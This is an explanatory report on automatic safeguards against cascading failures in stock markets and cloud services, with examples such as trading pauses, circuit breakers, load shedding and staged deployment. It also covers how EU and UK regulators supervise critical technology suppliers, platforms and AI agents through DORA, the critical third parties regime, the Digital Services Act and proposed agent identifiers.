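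Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but traders need to know what the stocks in the basket are worth. Safeguards against extreme selling kept nearly half of the stocks these funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. If a fund holds ten stocks in equal amounts, and five of them have not opened and might open anywhere from 5% to 15% down, the fund's value is uncertain by about 5%, far more than a trader normally earns from arbitrage. Hedge Fund Alpha reports that many market makers stopped this kind of trading altogether. It adds that the bands were meant for trouble in a single stock, such as a mistyped order.

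Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all the shares it held opened on time. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, studied 926 funds and found that a pause was more likely where trading volume had jumped or where traders had withdrawn their offers. The quarter of funds most closely correlated with the S&P 500 index were 21 times more likely to pause than the least correlated quarter. This may be because investors in a hurry to get out of US shares sold these funds first.

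The 327 products paused more than three times each on average, so a single five-minute pause was often not enough to produce a lasting price.

### The market-wide pauses of March 2020

A second rule stops the whole market. The exchanges call it a "circuit breaker", a name that software engineers use for a different device. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), all trading in US shares stops for at least 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each of the two shorter pauses can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 pm.

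The exchanges have had trouble choosing the thresholds that trigger a pause. In October 1997, a fall of only 4.5% in the Dow Jones index triggered a 30-minute pause. Prices fell further when trading resumed, and a second pause closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the thresholds so far that the Flash Crash did not reach the lowest one, and they lowered them after that crash.

The current version of the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

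| Date | Pause began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time. Futures took longer because the exchange where the E-mini trades heard about each pause on a conference call and then had to stop them by hand. This took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts traded.

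The Working Group concludes that the pauses calmed the market without doing harm. Its members came from the exchanges that run the pauses and from large trading and investment firms. The report cannot show what prices would have done without the pauses. Its summary compares price swings after the pauses with those of January 2020, a quiet month, but in the detailed analysis the swings were closer to those on other turbulent days that spring, except for funds. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the pauses worked as designed than that they helped.

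### Using the time

A pause leaves a trading program's rules unchanged, so a program that would have sold at 10:00 will sell at 10:15 if it has received no new information. Somebody therefore has to use the pause to find out whether a rumour is true, look for buyers, correct a faulty program or raise cash. Even the five-second pause of 2010 gave buyers time to return, though a person could have done very little in that time.

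Exchanges have since made these pauses more useful. After a market-wide pause, index futures now restart five minutes before shares do, so share traders have a recent price to work from. If a reopening auction would produce an extreme price, some exchanges also postpone it, widen the range of acceptable prices and try again. In March 2020, trading in funds on exchanges that did this was less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

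At night there may be too few traders to make use of a pause. Five US exchanges are due to begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more*. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands for the hours from 9 pm to 4 am but no automatic pauses. The bands start 20% above and below the evening's reference prices. If a share closed at $25 and last traded at $24 before 7:45 pm, it could trade overnight between $19.20 and $30. The listing exchange may stop trading in a share, but the share then stays closed until a session after that night, when there are more buyers and sellers.

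### Do traders rush to sell before a pause?

A trader who expects a trading pause may sell early to avoid being stuck, which brings the pause closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In 2016 a US advisory group wanted the first threshold for a pause raised back to 10%, partly because selling in China seemed to have intensified as prices approached a 7% limit there.

The Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. The index fell no more than 6.1% on 11 March, short of the 7% threshold for a pause, and on the days with pauses it kept falling past 7% after trading resumed. But this evidence is about where prices settled, and the theory is about how fast people sell just before the threshold. More direct research by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the pauses.

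The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold for a pause. That could happen without any magnet effect, because the market only reaches the threshold on days when prices are falling fast. In a theoretical model by Chen and co-authors, described by MIT Sloan, having a market-wide pause mechanism generally lowers share prices. Whether that result applies to real markets depends on how closely the model's investors resemble real ones.

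Four pauses are a small sample, and three of them began within six minutes of the open, so there was little trading beforehand to study. Traders have the strongest reason to rush as the market's fall nears 20%, because trading stops for the day at that point. The market has never fallen that far under the current rule, and the Working Group draws no conclusion about that threshold.

### Limits on orders before they reach the market

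Pauses act after prices have moved. The SEC's Market Access Rule (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), which Knight Capital broke, is meant to stop bad orders earlier. It requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. It must keep the financial checks under its own control, review them every year, and have its chief executive certify them.

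The rule needs both kinds of check because they catch different mistakes. Citigroup's trader entered one enormous order, which a limit on the size of each order can catch. Knight's router sent millions of orders that each looked ordinary, so only a limit on the total could have caught them. Knight's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so if its $2 million limit had blocked orders, the router would have stopped after about a second. But a limit that low might also have interrupted normal trading on a busy day, which gives firms a reason to set limits too high.

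FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms left certain types of order out of their price checks, set unreasonable limits, or relied on a supplier's tool without understanding how it worked.

Each broker's limits cover only the orders that go through that broker. If ten brokers each let customers sell $100 million of the same share, all ten can comply with the rule while the market receives $1 billion of sell orders.

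### Stopping overload in cloud services

Cloud engineers have comparable tools. One is the software circuit breaker, code in the calling program that counts failed calls. When too many fail, it blocks further calls for a while and immediately returns an error instead. It then allows a few trial calls and resumes normal service if they succeed. In the earlier example of a shop whose payment program ran out of memory while waiting for a slow bank, a circuit breaker would have kept the program running, and shoppers would have seen a message to try later.

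A circuit breaker can also turn a partial failure into a complete one. Suppose the bank keeps its accounts on ten machines and one breaks, so a tenth of payments fail. A circuit breaker set to trip at a 10% failure rate would also block the nine tenths that would have gone through.

Retry limits prevent retry storms. In the earlier example, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and a normal load of 700 stayed down after a one-minute dip because every client retried. If clients could send only one retry for every ten first attempts, the load would never exceed 770. The queue would reach about 9,000 requests instead of 38,000, and would clear about 40 seconds after capacity returned. But some requests that would have succeeded on a second attempt would fail.

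With load shedding, an overloaded server turns some requests away at once so that it can answer the rest in time. Suppose 1,400 requests a second reach this service, and rejecting one takes a tenth of the work of answering it. If the server answers *x* requests, then

*x* + 0.1 × (1,400 − *x*) = 1,000,

so *x* is about 955. Without load shedding, almost all its answers would reach clients that had stopped waiting. Load shedding also protects servers that have just restarted, many of which collapsed under waiting requests during Microsoft's recovery in November 2026. It works badly if rejected clients retry at once, so it needs retry limits too.

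### Cells and staged deployment

Engineers can also limit how many customers a failure affects. A company with a million customers might run ten copies of its service, called cells, each with its own servers and database. If one customer's unusual request crashes a database, only the 100,000 customers in that cell lose service.

Isolated cells need more total spare capacity than a shared system. Suppose each of ten cells occasionally gets a surge of 500 extra requests a second, and no more than two have a surge at once. A shared system would need room for 1,000 extra requests a second, but the isolated cells would need room for 5,000 because none can use another's spare capacity. Letting them share capacity would save money, but an overload could then spread between them.

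Isolation does not help if every cell receives the same faulty update, so engineers install updates in stages and check for problems before starting the next stage. This works well against faults that appear immediately. CrowdStrike's update of July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million computers soon after they received it. If the company had sent it to 1% of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and engineers could have stopped the rollout.

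Staged deployment is much less likely to catch latent defects. If a defect causes trouble only when several conditions coincide, which happens on 1 day in 100, a one-week stage has about a 7% chance of exposing it, and a four-week stage has about a 25% chance. Microsoft's defect got through a staged deployment this way.

Longer stages would catch more defects but also delay repairs. This trade-off is especially difficult for security updates, because attackers can exploit a known weakness on every computer still waiting for its update. A firm might reasonably spend an hour on the first stage of an urgent security update and a month on that of a change that only makes the software faster.

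### When a safeguard becomes part of the failure

Automatic failover moves work away from a part that seems to have failed, on the assumption that the part really has failed and that the others have room for its work. In the AWS outage, health checks removed machines that were working. In the Microsoft outage, Teams switched to the gateway that Exchange Online was using, and traffic software later kept adding load to the servers that still responded.

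Failover is the right response when one machine breaks by itself, which is the most common kind of failure. An overloaded machine can miss the same signal, but removing it makes the overload worse. The number of machines that fail together helps distinguish the two cases. Suppose each of 100 servers independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given hour. The chance that ten particular servers all break is 1 in 10³⁰, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, so the chance that ten or more break in the same hour is less than 1 in 10¹⁶. If ten stop responding in the same hour, they almost certainly share a cause, such as an overload or a faulty health check.

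This is the reasoning behind a cap on how much capacity automation may remove. In the earlier example of a web service, removing two of the ten servers overloaded the other eight. Suppose a cap allows the traffic manager to remove only one:

- If the second server has really failed, it still gets a ninth of the traffic, and about 11% of requests fail.
- If the second server is healthy and the check is wrong, all nine servers cope and no requests fail.

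Either result is better than losing all ten servers. With half the load, though, the remaining eight could easily have handled every request, and the cap would make 11% of requests fail unnecessarily. A better cap would depend on how much spare capacity the other servers have, so they would need to report it.

Protecting one part can also move the problem to a part that someone else owns, as happened when market makers withdrew during the Flash Crash. A service that sheds load may send its customers to a rival that is already busy. Price bands prevent one version of this because they apply on every exchange at once, so a seller cannot take an order to an exchange that is still open. No comparable rule requires cloud providers to coordinate their failovers.

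### When people should be able to switch automation off

Whether an automatic limit or a person should step in depends partly on how fast the failure unfolds. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so an automatic limit had to act before people could. The AWS outage lasted hours, which gave engineers time to discover that the health checks were wrong and turn off automatic failover. People should be able to override automation when they can learn something that the automation cannot detect.

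It makes sense to let one person stop a program but to require a second person's agreement to lift a limit. Knight's staff needed the authority to disconnect a malfunctioning router before they had diagnosed the fault. Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings without asking anyone.

Pausing a system contains a failure only where stopping is safe, and it may not be safe if many trading firms stop at once. Switching off health checks is safe while the machines are healthy, but if some have failed, the system will keep sending users to them. Designers therefore need to work out in advance what the system will do with each safeguard turned off.

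The switch must also work during the failure. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own tools before they could repair the database's addresses. US exchanges reduce this risk by rehearsing the market-wide pause, which they tested four times a year at the time of the Working Group's report. The Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part at least once a year and confirm that their systems can receive the messages to stop and restart trading.

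## How regulators supervise systems that span many firms

Financial regulators license firms individually and can inspect or fine each one. This works for a failure that starts and ends inside one firm. But a cloud provider that hundreds of banks rent from may not need a financial licence. And when one firm's service overloads another's during a failover, inspectors may find nothing wrong at either firm.

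Regulators cannot practically inspect every connection between firms. According to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, European financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. That implies almost 19,000 firms, which can form about 180 million pairs. Most pairs never deal with each other, but no regulator has a complete list of those that do. Lawmakers have therefore mostly focused supervision on the few companies that many others depend on.

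### Cloud providers to European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies to be able to withstand, respond to and recover from technology failures, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. They must report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* lists terms that those contracts must contain, including rights to inspect the supplier, recover data and end the contract.

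A small bank is unlikely to be able to inspect Amazon, so DORA also lets regulators supervise critical suppliers directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities chose these suppliers by combining the registers from financial firms, assessing how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it, and hearing the suppliers' objections. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

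One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each company. It can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months (article reproduced by Springlex, 2022). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is at most about €2.7 million a day and €500 million in total, or 0.5% of annual turnover.

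The penalty can force a company to hand over documents or admit inspectors, but not to follow a recommendation. A company that rejects one has to explain why, and the overseer can publish the refusal. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service. That threat is hard to carry out because a bank may need years to move its payment systems to another cloud, and a hurried move could cause the kind of outage the regulator wants to prevent.

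Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* says that about 29% of major incidents in the first year began with failures at third-party providers and only 10% involved cybersecurity. Two thirds of the major incidents caused little or no disruption. But firms report incidents individually, so one failure can appear many times. The report says that a February 2025 outage of the euro area's central payment services and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal each produced a large number of incident reports. With no earlier year for comparison, the figures cannot show whether DORA has reduced outages. The authorities were still building up parts of their supervision in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward*.

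### The UK's critical third parties

Britain has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee it jointly. The first four designations, covering subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

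Designated suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The detailed rules also require them to rehearse for severe disruptions, assess themselves every year and, within twelve months of designation, map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each critical service. Regulators can gather information and make rules for these suppliers, according to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They can also publicly censure a supplier or restrict its work for financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

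The regime offers limited protection against cloud failures. It covers only the important services that a supplier sells to the financial sector, so it does not directly protect hospitals and courts, which both lost email in Microsoft's November 2026 outage. Banks also remain responsible for managing their suppliers, so they cannot leave the whole problem to the regulator, but they still have to plan for failures in systems they cannot see into.

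Google's London outage came three months after its designation, and Microsoft's came four months after. Both fell within the twelve months allowed for mapping, so neither is good evidence against the regime. Similar outages in 2028 would be a fairer test.

No developer of AI models is on the British list in its own right. A parliamentary committee has said the government may need to add specific AI firms as financial firms use them more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. In the EU, the supervisory authorities issued a statement in July 2026 on the risks of the most advanced AI models. It sets out what financial firms should expect of their suppliers but puts no new legal duties on the suppliers.

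### Platforms and systemic risk

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year how its service, including its recommender system, could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to users' mental health. It must then take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks. It must also pay for a yearly audit, though the first audits relied on very uneven tests. Finally, it must give researchers access to data. They can request public data directly, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply through a national regulator for unpublished data.

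The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover. It had issued three fines by the end of July 2026, all listed in *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* (Jahangir, 2026).

| Platform | Date | Fine | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data |
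| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | A vague risk assessment that did not properly examine how recommendations and influencers could promote illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | A poor risk assessment and weak measures against illegal products |

Regulators came closest to supervising interactions in the two shopping cases. The Commission expected Temu to examine the effect of the influencers who promote its products, even though Temu does not employ most of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU hits Temu with largest-ever fine under Digital Services Act*. AliExpress had overlooked how its own recommendation and advertising systems were promoting illegal goods, and had relied on a single number that did not measure whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*.

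A poor measure can make failure look like success. Suppose a marketplace removes 1,000 illegal listings, and sellers repost 90% of whatever it removes. If it keeps removing them, it will eventually report

1,000 + 900 + 810 + … = 10,000 removals,

ten times as many as if nobody had reposted anything. A platform that counted removals would appear to be doing better because its sellers were evading it.

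AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and plans to appeal, according to *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (Oelofse, 2026). The company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

On 6 November 2026 the Commission went further and objected to a feedback loop itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that the more users interact with one kind of video, the more of it they see, which can be harmful when the videos are about sadness or body image. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the Commission thinks it may not change the feed enough because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. For example, if one click on the button took three points from a topic's score and each video watched to the end added one, the score would rise overall if a user clicked once and then watched four more videos on that topic to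 the end.

The European Commission's finding that TikTok's recommendation algorithm breaches the Digital Services Act is preliminary, and outsiders cannot yet judge the evidence behind it. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" (quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* lists possible remedies, such as ignoring viewing time, relying more on what users say they want, and testing the algorithm regularly. Regular testing seems the safest of these, because a feed built on users' stated preferences had mixed results when Milli and colleagues tried it on Twitter.

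The Commission can also settle a case by accepting binding promises. In November 2026 it accepted Meta's commitment to give Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible ways to complain, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). A working complaints system is easy to verify, but nobody has yet published a measurement of whether any of these decisions has reduced harm to the platforms' users.

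Each platform assesses only its own service. If one platform removes a group of accounts and their owners move to a rival, the first platform can report a lower risk even though the group has lost few of its followers.

### Testing trading programs and exchanges

Under EU rules in force since 2018, firms must test a trading algorithm before they use it and whenever they change it substantially. The tests must show that it will not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Firms then introduce it with limits on the size and number of its orders. They must monitor it in real time, be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and check every year that their systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. Exchanges must provide a test environment and require their members to certify that they have tested their algorithms.

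These rules address Knight Capital's mistakes well. They do less about a crash like that of 2010, because a firm cannot include its rivals' real programs in its test market, so it can certify that its own program is orderly only against the programs it thought to simulate. High-frequency traders' programs would probably have passed such tests, since they did not change their behaviour on the day of the crash.

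In the United States, the SEC's Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, adopted in 2014, covers infrastructure that many firms share, namely exchanges, the larger alternative venues, clearing houses and the processors that combine market data. They must maintain enough capacity, notify the SEC of significant failures immediately, and keep backup sites far enough from their main sites that one disaster will not disable both. The most critical systems should be running again within two hours. Each year the exchanges choose important member firms to take part in a joint test of the backups. The regulation is one of the few that require testing of connections between firms.

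The rule does not cover most brokers. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest ones but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so Knight's router would still fall outside it. The backups can also cause failures. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange skipped the opening auction in many shares and later cancelled thousands of trades. The exchange blamed a manual error involving its disaster recovery system. One such failure does not show that backup sites are a bad idea, and there are no exchanges outside the rule to compare with.

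### Investigating failures in public

Companies usually investigate their own outages and choose what to disclose, even in detailed accounts like those AWS and Microsoft published. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the agency that investigates US aviation accidents. Such a board would collect evidence from every firm involved and publish its findings.

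Aviation investigators look for the causes of accidents to prevent more of them, and they leave blame to others. US courts cannot use the investigators' official conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Separating investigation from blame would help after an event like the CrowdStrike failure, where Delta and CrowdStrike each have a financial reason to emphasise the other's mistakes. Airliners have become very safe under this system, but engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from investigations.

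The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major cyberattacks, provides closer evidence. In 2024 the board reported on an intrusion into Exchange Online, the same Microsoft service that failed in November 2026. Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the attackers obtained a crucial key, and corrected it only after the board questioned the company repeatedly. An outside investigator can therefore find errors in a company's account that customers would otherwise have had to accept.

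Such an arrangement can also be fragile. The board could not compel firms to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating attacks on telephone companies. A permanent board would need legal powers and protection from sudden dismissal.

### Mapping dependencies and rehearsing failures

Suppose three banks each buy fraud detection from a different supplier, and all three suppliers rent servers in the same data centre. The banks' contracts with their suppliers would not show this shared dependency, so regulators would also need records of the suppliers' own suppliers. DORA's registers, which cover direct suppliers and the subcontractors that support important services, are the largest attempt so far to collect such records. British firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK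 designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

The registers have already helped identify which suppliers to designate, but they are less useful for predicting a failure because a contract does not record what software does in an emergency. A bank's register could list both Teams and Exchange Online without showing that a routing problem would push one service's traffic onto the other's servers. Supervisors could ask critical suppliers to disclose these automatic rules, but the rules change with every software update.

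Stress tests can reveal some of what maps leave out. The Bank of England ran one across the financial system in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. Each described how it would respond to the same severe market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of those responses, gave the firms the result, and asked what they would do next. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend, which neither side could have discovered by testing only its own plans.

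That exercise supports testing firms together, but it asked people what they would do rather than running their software. A similar test for cloud services could ask every large customer of one region where it would move its work if the region failed, then add up the load each of the other regions would receive. If ten customers each planned to move 5,000 servers' worth of work to the same region, and it had room for 20,000, each plan would look sound on its own, but at most four could succeed. Nobody has shown that such tests reduce outages, although this one would cost little compared with a real failure.

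### Identifying AI agents

Supervisors have to recognise AI agents before they can map them. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that an agent should carry an identifier linked to information such as who is responsible for it and which incidents have involved it. A firm could refuse to deal with an agent without an identifier, and an investigator could trace an action back to someone able to stop it.

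Financial markets already use simpler forms of identification. EU rules require firms to record which algorithm made each trading decision, and India introduced identifiers for small investors' trading algorithms in 2025. These examples show that identification is feasible where every order has to pass through a licensed broker. It is harder on the open web because an agent can pretend to be a person, and the operators most likely to cause deliberate harm have the least reason to register.

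The information in an identifier matters more than its existence. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents running on one model sold together after a fake headline. If their identifiers named only 400 different owners, a regulator would see a varied group of small investors. If they also named the model, the regulator could see the shared weakness before the headline appeared. Somebody would still have to test how the model reacts to a headline. No trial has yet measured whether identifiers prevent failures or speed up recovery.

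### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Rules like these can favour large companies. If an audit and its paperwork cost €1 million a year, that is 0.1% of turnover for a company that turns over €1 billion and 10% for one that turns over €10 million. Customers may also treat official supervision of Amazon or Microsoft as a reason to avoid smaller rivals. Regulators reply that the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and a small number of suppliers, and the FCA states that designation is not the same as authorisation. These replies address the cost to small companies better than the effect on customers, since regulators cannot control how a cautious bank interprets the list of designated suppliers.

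Secrecy is harder to deal with. In 2015 the CFTC proposed that trading firms make their source code available to it without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak could destroy the value of their strategies, and the CFTC dropped the plan in 2020. A public map of dependencies would also show attackers which data centre to target. But a regulator can test many systems without reading their code. The European Commission, for example, used AliExpress as an ordinary customer would and treated the results as evidence. A regulator can also keep a full map confidential and publish only how concentrated the market is.

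Regulators also withhold information. The Commission did not publish its decision against X, which a committee of the US House of Representatives released in January 2026. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission generally presumes that the evidence it collects will stay unpublished. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that when a campaign group asked why, the Commission answered that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. This is a weak reason to withhold the reasoning of a final decision, since other platforms could learn from it what the law requires, though the concern is fair when it comes to trade secrets.

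Regulators also have fewer engineers than the companies they supervise. The case against X took about two years, during which a feed could change many times. The Commission criticised AliExpress for having too few moderators for their workload, and a supervisor with a handful of specialists for each cloud provider has a similar problem. Regulators can get outside help, as the Commission did when it used evidence from civil society groups against X. British regulators can require a critical supplier to commission a report from an independent expert. DORA makes critical suppliers pay for their own oversight, but funding does not fully solve the shortage of expertise, since the people who understand a provider's internal systems best usually work for that provider.

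### Where one country's authority ends

A cloud provider's engineers may be in Seattle while its customers are in Frankfurt. DORA requires critical suppliers from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary so that authorities can supervise them (European Parliament, *Digital finance*), but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A subsidiary can answer letters and accept penalties, but it may have no say over an update written at headquarters. To foresee Microsoft's November 2026 outage, European supervisors would have needed access to decisions made in the United States.

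Several regulators may ask the same company for different things. After Britain designated it a critical supplier, Bloomberg called for "a coherent global approach". British and EU authorities agreed in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight of critical suppliers and share information. This could spare companies from running the same test twice and let one regulator warn another during an outage. The agreement does not create common rules, and the United States is not part of it.

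Political conflict may be a greater obstacle than duplicated paperwork. Republicans in Congress describe the Digital Services Act as censorship, and released the X decision as part of their campaign against it. Alaphilippe argues that the Commission could have answered the charge by publishing the decision itself, since it concerns deceptive badges and missing data rather than which opinions X should remove. Better publicity would not settle whether European regulators should decide how American platforms work, but it would let people argue about what the Commission did.
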